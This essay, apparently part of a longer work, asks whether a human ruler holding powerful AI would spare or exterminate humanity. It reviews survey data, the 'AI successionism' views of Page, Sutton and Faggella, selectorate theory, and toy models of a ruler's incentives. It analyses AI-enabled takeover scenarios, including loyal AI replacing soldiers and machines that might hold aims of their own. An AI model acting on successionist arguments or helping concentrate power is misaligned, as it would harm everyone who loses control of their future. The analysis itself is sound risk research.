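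Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked about extinction directly, using a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead, or the one between 80 percent and 100 percent dead. Anyone who chose the second difference regarded extinction as uniquely bad, since that difference involves fewer deaths than the first.

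Parfit thought the second difference was greater, because only extinction destroys the whole future. Most members of the public disagreed. Schubert and colleagues then gave other participants different versions of the question. In one the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. In a third they reminded participants about the long-term future, and in a fourth they told participants that humanity would have a very long and happy future if it survived. The table shows what percentage of the participants who gave the expected ranking judged extinction uniquely bad.

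| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47 | 29 | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50 | 39 | not asked |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 |

The American result for sterilisation could be due to chance, but the other changes are large. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually think about the victims and forget the future unless someone mentions it. This suggests that most people oppose extinction mainly because it kills people. A ruler who did not care about strangers' deaths would lack that reason, and might never have considered another.

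The experiment could not measure how many people want extinction, because its main question went only to participants who had ranked extinction as the worst outcome. In the original version, 44 of 257 British participants and 34 of 99 Oxford students ranked the outcomes differently. They did not necessarily want humanity to end, since some may have thought that life after losing 80 percent of the population would be worse than extinction, and others may have misread the instructions.

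Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking whether humanity should end. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, they asked whether extinction within about the next century would be good, bad or neither. In 2022, 6.5 percent of 185 Americans said "good", as did 9.1 percent of 143 Chinese respondents in 2023 and 6.8 percent of 251 Americans in 2024. Between 66 and 70 percent of each sample said "bad", and the rest said "neither". An earlier survey by Schubert and colleagues offered only "bad" and "not bad", and 78 percent of 183 Americans chose "bad". Most respondents therefore thought extinction would be bad, but a fifth to a quarter said they were neutral when given the option.

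Only 42 people across the three samples answered "good," and a few careless or joking respondents can greatly distort the figures for an answer this rare. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 12 percent of online panel members under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Coleman and colleagues removed people who failed an attention check, including 59 of the 202 Chinese recruits, but such checks don't catch everyone. If 5 percent of the remaining respondents had picked one of the three answers at random, about 1.7 percent of the sample would have said "good" even if nobody believed it. About a fifth of the sample would have had to answer at random to produce the American figures, so random answers probably don't explain everything. Joking respondents could account for more of the "good" answers, since they don't choose at random and "good" is the funniest of the three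 options.

Even a sincere answer is only an opinion about an outcome. If 6.5 percent of American adults really thought extinction would be good, that would be about 17 million people, and hardly any have tried to cause it. Other surveys are less relevant. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but they were predicting it and may well have dreaded it.

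The surveys are more informative about accepting a risk of extinction. The median American in the 2022 study by Coleman and colleagues put the chance of extinction over the next hundred years at 5 percent, but said the chance would have to reach 30 percent before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority. Respondents in the 2024 sample ranked preventing extinction below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People can sincerely regard extinction as terrible and still put other goals ahead of reducing a substantial chance of it, and there is no obvious reason a ruler would be different.

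### Dark traits and the pursuit of power

The average citizen's opinion is a poor guide to what powerful people want if unusual people are more likely to gain power. Psychologists use the term "dark traits" for several dispositions that involve callousness towards others. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration. Machiavellianism is a cold, calculating readiness to manipulate people. Psychopathy combines a lack of empathy or remorse with impulsiveness, and sadism is enjoyment of other people's suffering. Everyone has these traits to some degree, and only extreme cases are disorders. The traits tend to occur together, so researchers have proposed that they share a "dark core". PsyPost's *People with dark personality traits see the world as fundamentally meaningless* describes this core as a tendency to maximise one's own benefit while disregarding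 or accepting harm to others.

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that people high in these traits are more likely than others to seek power and to win it. Such people want status and control more than most people do, and will lie, betray allies or kill rivals to get them. Althaus and Baumann cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples, and worry that someone similar with advanced technology could do lasting damage. Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeovers relies on a similar expectation about who would seize power.

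In 2010 the psychologists Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed 203 managers and executives whom companies had picked for development programmes. About 4 percent met a standard threshold for psychopathy, compared with perhaps 1 percent of the general population, but that 4 percent was only eight people. A 2015 review by Emily Grijalva and colleagues found that narcissists were more likely than others to emerge as leaders, apparently because they tend to be outgoing.

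However, a 2019 meta-analysis by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé found only a weak tendency for psychopathic people to become leaders. Cameron Anderson and colleagues measured students' personalities and traced them more than a decade later. Those who had been selfish, combative and manipulative had gained no more power at work than the others. Their aggression helped them, but their poor relationships with colleagues cancelled the advantage.

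Offices are a weak test of the argument, however, because managers can't have their rivals killed. A revolution or a party purge may reward ruthlessness much more. Small advantages also compound when a person has to win several contests in a row. Suppose that 1 percent of those entering politics are highly psychopathic, and that they are twice as likely as everyone else to be promoted in each of four rounds. Their ratio to everyone else would rise from 1:99 to 16:99, so about 14 percent of those at the top would be highly psychopathic.

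Hardly any ruler has taken a personality test, so nobody knows whether the real advantage is that large. Researchers instead ask experts to rate leaders from a distance, or work from biographies, and either way the raters know what the leader did. If they call Stalin a psychopath because he had so many people killed, the diagnosis isn't independent evidence of why he did it.

### Traits that might lead to a wish for extinction

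Even if the selection argument is right, most dark traits give a ruler reasons to keep people alive. A narcissist needs admirers, and a sadist needs victims. A sadistic ruler might make survival worse than death, and Althaus and Baumann are more concerned about that kind of future than about extinction. Machiavellianism is a way of pursuing goals and could serve almost any goal. A psychopathic ruler who feels nothing for others may let them die as a side effect or gamble with their lives, but indifference to people is not a reason to want them dead.

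Spite is a more worrying possible motive. Bertrams and Krispenz measured the dark core partly with a statement that expresses a wish to make some people suffer, even if that means going to hell with them. The prospect of his own death would not deter a ruler who felt that way about everyone. But the statement mentions only "some people", and spite is normally directed at particular people.

People who despair or hate mankind don't need others alive to admire them or to be their victims. Some evidence links despair to certain dark traits. *Dark Triad, Depression, Anhedonia and Alexithymia* cites an analysis of 31 studies in which people high in psychopathy and Machiavellianism had more symptoms of depression, while narcissists did not. Schönegger (2022), in *What's up with anti-natalists*, found that people high in the same two traits were more likely to think it wrong to have children, and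 that depression explained part of the link. However, *Introduction and Validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)* criticises this and similar studies for using measures of antinatalism that nobody had tested for reliability. People can also oppose births but reject killing as a way to bring about extinction, as Benatar does, and most depressed people are no danger to others.

Researchers know even less about hatred of mankind. The misanthropy measure in the German study includes the statement "I sometimes feel hatred toward mankind or at least a part of it". A Nazi official who hated Jews and loved Germans could have agreed with it, so agreement does not distinguish people who hate everyone from people who hate one group.

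These attitudes may also develop after someone takes power. Bertrams and Krispenz treat misanthropy as a result of embittering experiences, not as a fixed part of personality. Petersen and colleagues regard the Need for Chaos as a response to circumstances. In their data, it was most closely linked to feeling that one was losing one's place in society, while craving status made little difference among people who felt they were at the top. Their respondents were ordinary Americans, but if rulers react the same way, a dictator would have little wish for destruction while secure and might develop one as he began to lose control.

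## What AI builders have said about extinction and replacement

Some of the people who build AI, or control the companies that build it, may soon be able to decide whether humanity survives. A handful of them would like AI to replace humanity, and journalists have begun to call them "AI successionists". *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes a definition from Vox, which describes successionists as people who think AI is our rightful heir and that we should hand the world over to it, even if we go extinct as a result. Most heads of the leading laboratories say instead that extinction would be terrible and that AI might cause it, though they continue to build AI.

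### Larry Page at second hand

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is the most powerful person associated with replacement, but almost all the evidence of his view comes from two other people. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described an argument between Page and Elon Musk at a party in 2015. In Tegmark's summary, Page thought that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that letting digital minds be free would almost certainly turn out well. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* prints this as a quotation from Page, but the wording is Tegmark's.

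Musk gave a harsher version under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded and later left. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived, then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk also testified that Page predicted a utopia. If Page expected a utopia, he may have answered his friend's question about extinction carelessly.

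Tegmark published his account, including the accusation of speciesism, years before the lawsuit, so that part of the story is fairly well supported. Musk is the only source for the remark about everyone dying. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, and the story supported his claim that he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity. The jury found for OpenAI in May (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but its verdict does not establish what Page said.

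Neither Tegmark nor Musk describes Page as wanting anyone killed. In Tegmark's account, Page would not resist the machines, and in Musk's, he would tolerate extinction as a side effect. Page stopped running Google's parent company in 2019, but he and co-founder Sergey Brin still control most of the shareholder votes. Together they can choose the board that oversees Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory. An argument at a party is weak evidence of how Page would use that power.

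Musk has since posted something that sounds closer to Page's view. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", as Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has no further function. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took the post to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. But Musk did not say what should happen to people afterwards, and he often posts jokes. In court six months earlier, he had called Page's alleged indifference insane.

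### Richard Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton helped to create reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that "succession" to AI or to technologically augmented humans is inevitable. His argument had four steps: no single authority speaks for humanity or can decide how the world should run; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

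The last two steps are predictions that could fail. Even if all four steps are right, it follows only that power will pass to someone else, and people could lose control of the future and still live long lives. An outcome also isn't welcome just because it is inevitable. The New Atlantis points out that we don't treat the certainty of each person's death as a justification for suicide or homicide.

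Sutton therefore needs a separate argument that succession would be good. He told Patel that the universe has passed through stages of dust, stars and life, and that designed minds are the next. He said living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed beings can understand and improve themselves. He also said he is open to change because he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad". Patel replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis even though Nazis were human. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over governments or atom bombs. That may be true, but people without influence could still lose their lives.

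His statements about human survival are mixed. Truthdig quotes him as saying that AI might "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist succession. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal that if humans really were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK". But he also told Patel that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". These statements suggest that he would not kill anyone or force anyone out, but would not mourn the species if it gradually died out.

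Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta and has co-founded a small research institute. Landymore notes that Sutton does not run a big technology company or design its models. Sutton also distrusts concentrated power. In a Singapore lecture reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said that many calls for AI safety are really calls for centralised control, and urged his audience to resist them. Someone with those politics is unlikely to try to seize the world, although his encouragement may matter to people with fewer scruples.

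### Moravec, Dietrich and a planned exit

The roboticist Hans Moravec went further. In a 1989 article that Truthdig quotes, he "cheerfully concludes" that humanity is in its final century and offers ideas for speeding up its end. He called the machines he expected to succeed us the children of our minds. His proposals were gentler than that sounds. In *Robot* (1999), he imagined people living comfortably for a time as pensioners, supported by taxes on companies run by robots. The New Atlantis describes a later stage in his forecast, in which machines spread through space and convert all matter, living or dead, into computing hardware, perhaps running a simulation of the nature they have absorbed. Moravec expected people to dwindle or to become machines themselves. He worked at Carnegie Mellon University and never controlled the resources of a large AI company.

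The philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), comes closest to wanting extinction. He argues that humans are destroying other species on the scale of an asteroid impact, and that some of our worst behaviour, including child abuse and rape, evolved, so moral education will not cure it. He thinks art, science and kindness are worth keeping, but that engineers could build those into machines and leave out the rest. He concludes that once we have made such machines, we should "exit, stage left".

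Dietrich considers the objection that his machines would find the universe pointless, because they would inherit a finished scientific worldview and never feel awe. He replies that unsolved philosophical problems, such as consciousness and free will, would give them plenty to wonder at. His argument is weaker on evolved tendencies, because how often people act on them can change. Homicide rates in western Europe have fallen to a small fraction of their medieval level, far too quickly for genetic change to explain. If laws and customs can reduce violence that much, the case for replacing people is much weaker.

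He never explains how eight billion people would disappear. He writes of bowing out with dignity, which suggests that people would agree to it rather than be killed, and he calls the plan "a modest proposal", a phrase from Swift that the Gaia Liberation Front also borrowed. He defended the idea against critics for years, so he probably wasn't just joking. When he wrote it, his only power came from a university post and editing a journal.

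The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that the resources people use could eventually support artificial creatures with better lives, and that we should then "engineer our extinction". Torres (2025) quotes his proposal in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*: people would choose to have artificial children instead of natural ones. Nobody would be killed, and humanity would end when the last generation died of old age.

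### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher and podcaster, has done the most to turn such ideas into a movement. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer it rather than humanity to control the government and determine the future path of life. He thinks creating one should ultimately be the only moral aim of advanced AI.

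In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium on the idea in a San Francisco mansion. He says the guests included company founders and researchers from all the leading Western laboratories. He held another in New York that September. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that the former congressman Brad Carson said there that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told Carson that it was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. An invitation-only event attracts people who find its theme interesting, so the exchange is weak evidence of opinion in the laboratories.

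Faggella's definition is about who governs and leaves open whether people survive. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who once held similar beliefs, describes Faggella's view as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Faggella seems content for humanity to disappear if the successor is good enough, but he does not propose killing anyone.

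The word "you" in Faggella's definition is ambiguous. If every living person must prefer the successor, no AI will ever qualify, but if only its builders must, the definition gives everyone else no protection. Faggella leads no laboratory, so his influence depends on whether laboratory leaders share his preference.

### Building despite the danger

The leaders of the big AI laboratories have talked for years about the risk of human extinction. But Faggella said he held the San Francisco event because the laboratories know that AI as capable as people "is likely to end humanity" and do not talk about it, Tangermann reported. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". That year he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside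 pandemics and nuclear war. In February 2025 Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent. In September 2025 Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which covers disasters that people would survive as well as extinction.

These estimates are guesses, and nobody has a tested method for improving them, but they are very high by historical standards. Musk's figure is more than 60,000 times the limit that Arthur Compton reportedly set for the atomic bomb project. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) compared people today to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark thinks the AI systems that Anthropic and other companies are building are real creatures.

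The leaders usually justify continuing by citing the benefits, such as cures for diseases, and their belief that others will build the technology anyway. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be better for society but would require coordination. Amodei said on the same stage that he would also like more time, but that his company could not slow down while geopolitical rivals were building the same technology at a similar speed. Tens of thousands of people, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had signed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe and the public wants it, but the heads of the leading laboratories had not.

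The argument that a careful company should build AI because its rivals will build it anyway is coherent. Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone if the company stays out, and an 18 percent chance if it takes part. With eight billion people alive, taking part saves 160 million lives on average. But if its presence makes the others hurry and raises the risk to 22 percent, taking part causes 160 million more deaths on average. The history of AI companies gives some reason to worry about this. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they did not trust OpenAI, and Musk then founded xAI. Each was meant to be the responsible company, but together they added to the competition.

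Money is another motive. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when the jury found in its favour, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that it was still on course for one of the largest share offerings in history. At the trial, Musk argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to profit from it. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company.

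The heads of AI laboratories have stated the odds of extinction themselves and continued their work, which is the best evidence in this debate that competent people will knowingly risk everyone's life. It does not show that they want people to die. If they are sincere, they are accepting a risk and would be relieved if everyone survived.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the idea of AI replacing humanity spreads because it relieves the discomfort of building something that might end humanity. Extinction seems less tragic if people are cruel apes and machines are our noble heirs. This explains why someone might adopt the view, but it doesn't show that the view is false. The explanation also doesn't fit everyone. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an unnamed employee of a large laboratory who expects AI to rule people permanently. He told her that he didn't prefer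 this outcome, but that it was much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

### Torres's charge and the question of consent

Torres calls all of these views "pro-extinctionism" and thinks they are closer to the mainstream of Silicon Valley than to its fringe. The technology critic Jaron Lanier, who knows many AI researchers, told the Wall Street Journal that the people who believe humans should get out of the way are few but hold very influential positions, though he gave no numbers.

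Torres's category is too broad for predicting who might act. It includes the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated before saying yes when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive. It also includes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun. Yet Yudkowsky campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, because he expects it to kill everyone and leave nothing of value behind.

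Torres warns, more convincingly, that people can reject AI successionism and still want our species to end. Many transhumanists, who hope to transform the human body and mind with technology, want to become the successors themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Whether uploading counts as extinction depends on whether an upload is the same person. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci thinks it would be a copy, and uploading an expensive form of suicide. If Pigliucci is right, a ruler who uploaded everyone could kill all of humanity while believing he had made it immortal.

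Defenders of replacement reply that humanity matters because of what our lives contain, such as happiness, love, knowledge and art. If successors had more of these, a world without people could be better than ours, just as parents can be glad that their children surpass them. This argument depends on the successors having experiences, and nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. If the machines felt nothing, replacement would destroy everything it was supposed to preserve. The comparison with children is also incomplete, because parents don't usually have to die for their children to surpass them.

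Even if the successors' lives were wonderful, that would not give anyone the right to replace humanity with them. Most people think it wrong to kill a family and give its house to a happier one. *‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, by the technology writer Michael Parekh (November 2026), describes a growing belief that humanity will or should give AI control gently and by choice. But a few engineers and investors would make most of that choice. Altman acknowledged this problem in 2016, when he said that if he were not involved in OpenAI, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him.

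Extinction differs from the great changes that earlier generations never consented to, such as farming and nuclear weapons, because it would leave nobody to try to undo the damage. Those changes are therefore a weak precedent for imposing it without consent. Consent would also have to be nearly unanimous, as it would for the antinatalists' voluntary extinction, so anyone determined to bring about extinction would eventually have to coerce someone.

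### Means or side effect

Page, Sutton, Moravec and Faggella want the new minds to exist and, in some cases, to govern. They would apparently lose nothing they have said they want if people survived alongside these successors. They would tolerate the end of humanity as a side effect.

Dietrich and Shiller want human extinction as a means to other ends. Dietrich wants humans gone because he thinks we will keep harming one another and the rest of nature. But he tells people who hope to improve humanity through education to try it, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted extinction for its own sake. Shiller wants to free the resources that people use. That reason weakens if humanity's successors can leave Earth, since Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

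Harm to people can turn from a side effect of a plan into a means of carrying it out when they refuse to step aside. Someone who controlled an AI and wanted it to govern the world would have to decide what to do about millions of people who resisted it. Sutton's insistence on voluntary change would rule out force. Faggella's definition doesn't address the case, and there is no record of what Page would do.

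## Whether the reasons for sparing people survive absolute power

Rulers have often spared people because they needed them to supply food, money and soldiers. Two contributors to the LessWrong thread *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued about what a ruler would do if machines could meet those needs.

### The exchange of January 2025

The critic who objected that nobody had ever held enough power to test the claim about competent humans also argued that most past conquerors showed restraint because they had practical reasons to get along with other people. Hitler, for example, tried to protect his inner circle while pursuing genocide, but he needed its cooperation. The critic found it much more plausible that Hitler would have killed over 95 percent of humanity if he had faced no constraints and could easily have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred, including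 AIs.

Hitler might still have kept many Germans alive. But they would have had so little power compared with him that the critic saw hardly any moral difference between this outcome and extinction. The critic also wasn't reassured that brutal conquerors tend to be indifferent to other people's lives and don't actively want them dead. The AI in a well-known thought experiment is indifferent in the same way, and it destroys humanity because it wants to make as many paperclips as possible.

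The defender of the claim conceded that there was no direct evidence, but thought we know a good deal about what people want. The defender cited, for example, the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which starts with food and safety and rises through love and esteem to self-fulfilment. The defender argued that once people have met their physical needs, they mostly want others to feel and behave in certain ways towards them, which is impossible if nobody else exists. The defender also thought oppression was very different from extinction, because an oppressed population may one day be free.

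The critic answered that people never finish meeting their basic needs, because their standards keep rising. Two hundred years ago, calling air conditioning a necessity would have been laughable. People in rich countries keep pursuing wealth far beyond what they need and share little of it with strangers. The critic suggested that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling adds the same amount of satisfaction and more wealth is always better.

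This model supports the defender's case as much as the critic's. If a ruler could feed everyone with 0.01 percent of his wealth, doing so would reduce his satisfaction by about one seven-thousandth of what he would gain from doubling that wealth. He would gain by letting people starve, but so little that almost any other motive could outweigh the gain.

The defender then said that the argument did not depend on altruism, because people who want unconditional love and people who want everyone to cower before them both need other people. The defender guessed that an AI imitation would not satisfy either desire. The critic agreed that people's desires are largely about others, but replied that a ruler could satisfy them through terror. The critic also predicted that people would find AIs just as satisfying as human companions. An AI could be funnier, kinder, braver and more attractive than any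 person, and the critic did not think a silicon mind would be any less real. An uncaring dictator would therefore have a motive to replace the people around him.

The defender replied that hardly anything is as bad as extinction, except outcomes like endless torture. The defender conceded that the critic could be right about companionship, since some people already turn to chatbots for it, but guessed that most would still choose human beings if they could.

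By the end, neither contributor relied on a ruler's kindness. They disagreed about whether he would still want human company if he could have something else instead. He might also have other selfish reasons to keep people alive.

### Workers and supporters

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues developed selectorate theory, the leading theory of how rulers depend on supporters. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in power, which may be millions of voters in a democracy or a few generals, officials and relatives in a dictatorship. The theory assumes that rulers want above all to keep their position and that they keep it by rewarding the coalition.

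Suppose a ruler has 1,000 units of money to spend. He can build a water system worth 5 units to every resident, or divide the money among the supporters he needs. If he needs only 10 supporters, each would get 100, so he hands out the money and everyone else goes without clean water. If he needs 500, each would get only 2, so he builds the water system, which also benefits people whose support he doesn't need.

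But the ruler also has to get the 1,000 units from somewhere, so people outside the coalition matter to him as workers and taxpayers. Yelü Chucai reportedly used this argument to save the northern Chinese. In a 2010 study, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments facing a threat of revolution tended to provide more public goods if their revenue depended on their citizens' work. Those that relied on oil or foreign aid tended to restrict freedoms instead.

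AI could put every government in the position of the oil states. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. Labour has received about 60 percent of US national output for over a century. If AI did nearly all the work, that share would fall towards zero, and governments could tax AI profits instead of wages. They would then have less reason to educate people, keep them healthy or listen to them. The paper describes a gradual process driven by competition, with no seizure of power, but a ruler who had seized power could bring about the same change on purpose.

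Governments with oil money have not usually killed citizens whose work they didn't need. Qatar and Kuwait give their citizens generous benefits. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family and its allies took much of the oil wealth that arrived in the 1990s, and most people stayed poor. These cases suggest that rulers who don't need people's work are more likely to give them handouts or neglect them than to exterminate them. But all these governments still needed human soldiers and foreign customers, and the Gulf states also depend on millions of foreign workers.

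People's work would keep some value even after machines could do it. *AI-enabled coups* cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. If a robot does a job as well as a person for $1 an hour, the person's ten-hour day is worth up to $10, which is more than the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. If the robot costs 20 cents an hour, the same day is worth at most $2. A purely selfish ruler might keep feeding his workers for some time after he could replace them, and stop only when machines became very cheap.

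Machines could also replace the winning coalition. *AI-enabled coups* argues that a leader could eventually do without even his closest allies, because AI systems loyal to him would do their jobs. The ruler in the example could then keep all 1,000 units. Under selectorate theory, he would neglect everyone but have no motive to kill them. However, the theory explains what rulers do to stay in power, so it is little help in predicting what a ruler would do if nobody could remove him.

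### Soldiers who can refuse

Kulveit and colleagues write that human soldiers and police restrain a government because they may refuse orders or turn against it if it harms the part of the population they come from. *AI-enabled coups* likewise calls people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power.

This check has often failed to protect people the soldiers saw as outsiders. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a battalion of about 500 German reserve policemen. In July 1942, their commander ordered them to murder the Jews of Józefów, a Polish town. Before the killing began, he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen accepted. More men dropped out during the day, but the battalion still shot around 1,500 people.

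A plan to kill everyone would be much harder to carry out with human soldiers than with machines. The victims would eventually include the soldiers' own parents and children, so even soldiers who had obeyed every earlier order would have a strong reason to stop. The officials who obstructed Hitler's demolition order in 1945 had been willing to serve him until he threatened their own country. The need for human soldiers did little to prevent genocide, but it would probably be a strong barrier to omnicide, and replacing them with machines would remove it.

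Ideologies have also depended on people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an ideology hostile to all humans could never be fully carried out, because it needed enough living people to believe in it and spread it. Groups that wanted human extinction had trouble recruiting for much the same reason. If AI systems could spread and act on an ideology, it would no longer need human followers.

This check need not be lost. *AI-enabled coups* recommends building AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and ensuring that no single person directs enough of it to seize power. Machines that reliably refused illegal orders might restrain a leader better than the policemen at Józefów did. But these measures are meant to prevent a takeover, and a ruler who had already seized power could rewrite the law or retrain the machines.

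### Company, praise and fear

The critic's prediction about AI companions has some support. Kulveit and colleagues note that most people can't get limitless affection and patience from other people, while AI can readily supply both. Some people already have AI romantic partners, and a growing number describe AI models as close friends. But these people may turn to AI because they can't get enough company elsewhere. Many people would want to spend time with a ruler, so their choices are weak evidence of what he would choose.

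Chess gives some support to the view that reasons for sparing people would survive absolute power. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's programs are far stronger than any human. People still compete for the human championship, and audiences still watch. People seem to care how they compare with each other, and playing against a better machine does not replace that. A ruler who craved status might likewise want other people to exist, because he could not enjoy ranking above them if they were gone.

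Absolute power could also spoil the regard a ruler wants from others. Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) describes a master who wants recognition but gets it only from a slave, whose opinion he does not respect. A ruler who could have anyone killed would find it hard to tell whether any praise was sincere. If people's praise was as predictable as a machine's, he might come to see little difference between the two kinds of praise.

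Even if the defender is right, the argument gives the ruler a reason to spare only as many people as he wants around him. He may want a court of a few hundred, or crowds large enough to fill a stadium, but he would not notice if most of the world's eight billion people were gone.

### Heirs and the ruler's own survival

Another contributor to the thread named some advantages of a human tyrant over a machine. A human dies, his descendants may be better than he was, and others can harm his single body, which gives him a reason to cooperate. Someone replied that a person with powerful AI might become immortal and have superhuman protection from assassins.

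If that reply is right, the ruler would not need an heir. Heirs can even be a danger. When Mehmed III became Ottoman sultan in 1595, he had his nineteen brothers strangled so that none of them could claim the throne. But a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no such reason to kill his family. If he loved his children, he would probably want them to have friends and spouses, and their children would need partners outside the family. That is a fairly strong reason not to kill everyone, but sparing a few thousand people would be enough.

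While the ruler lives on Earth, he also has a reason not to poison the air, water and food he needs, or to release a virus that could kill him. This makes some kinds of accidental extinction less likely under a human ruler. That reason would weaken if he could live in a sealed shelter or came to believe he could survive as a computer program.

He might also keep people alive as protection against his machines, which could turn out to have aims of their own. A careful ruler would want engineers who could inspect and repair the machines. But those engineers would also be best able to turn the machines against him, so he might decide he was safer without them.

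### A sum for one subject

A simple sum shows how these reasons interact. Suppose a subject's value to the ruler is the work they do, plus the regard they provide (company, admiration or fear), minus the threat they pose and the resources needed to support them. The units are arbitrary, and nobody has measured any of these quantities.

| Situation | Work | Regard | Threat | Upkeep | Value to the ruler |
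|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Machines do the work but cannot yet protect the ruler | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| After full automation | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| After full automation, if the ruler wants no human regard | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.11 |

Before automation, the value of people's work outweighs every other factor. Even a ruler who cared nothing for his subjects' regard would be better off by 5 units for each one he kept alive. After full automation, he gains by keeping a person alive only if that person's regard is worth more to him than the 0.11 units that threat and upkeep together subtract. That amount is small enough that a mild liking for an audience could save people.

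The figure is lowest during the transition, when people no longer produce anything the ruler needs but can still rebel. He would then have the strongest motive to get rid of them, but would probably also find it hardest to do. He may still need human soldiers if his machines cannot protect him, and an attempt at mass killing could start the revolt he fears. He might buy people off instead. This stage would never occur if automation made him secure before it replaced his workers.

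A ruler might spare people whose value to him is negative, because killing them has disadvantages too. If killing each person lost him 0.2 units, he would do better to ignore subjects he valued at −0.11 each. Their survival would then depend on whether they still had land, water and tools. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, so humanity could go extinct without anyone deciding to kill people.

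It is also unrealistic to assume that every subject provides the same amount of regard, because a ruler probably gets less from his billionth admirer than from his first. Suppose that each of the first million subjects provides 1 unit and each additional subject provides less, so that the two-millionth provides half a unit and the ten-millionth a tenth. The regard from each additional subject would then fall below 0.11 units after about nine million people. The ruler would want those nine million to live, but the other 99.9 percent of today's population would have a negative value to him. On these numbers, both contributors would be right, because the ruler would want human company but have no selfish reason to spare the vast majority of people.

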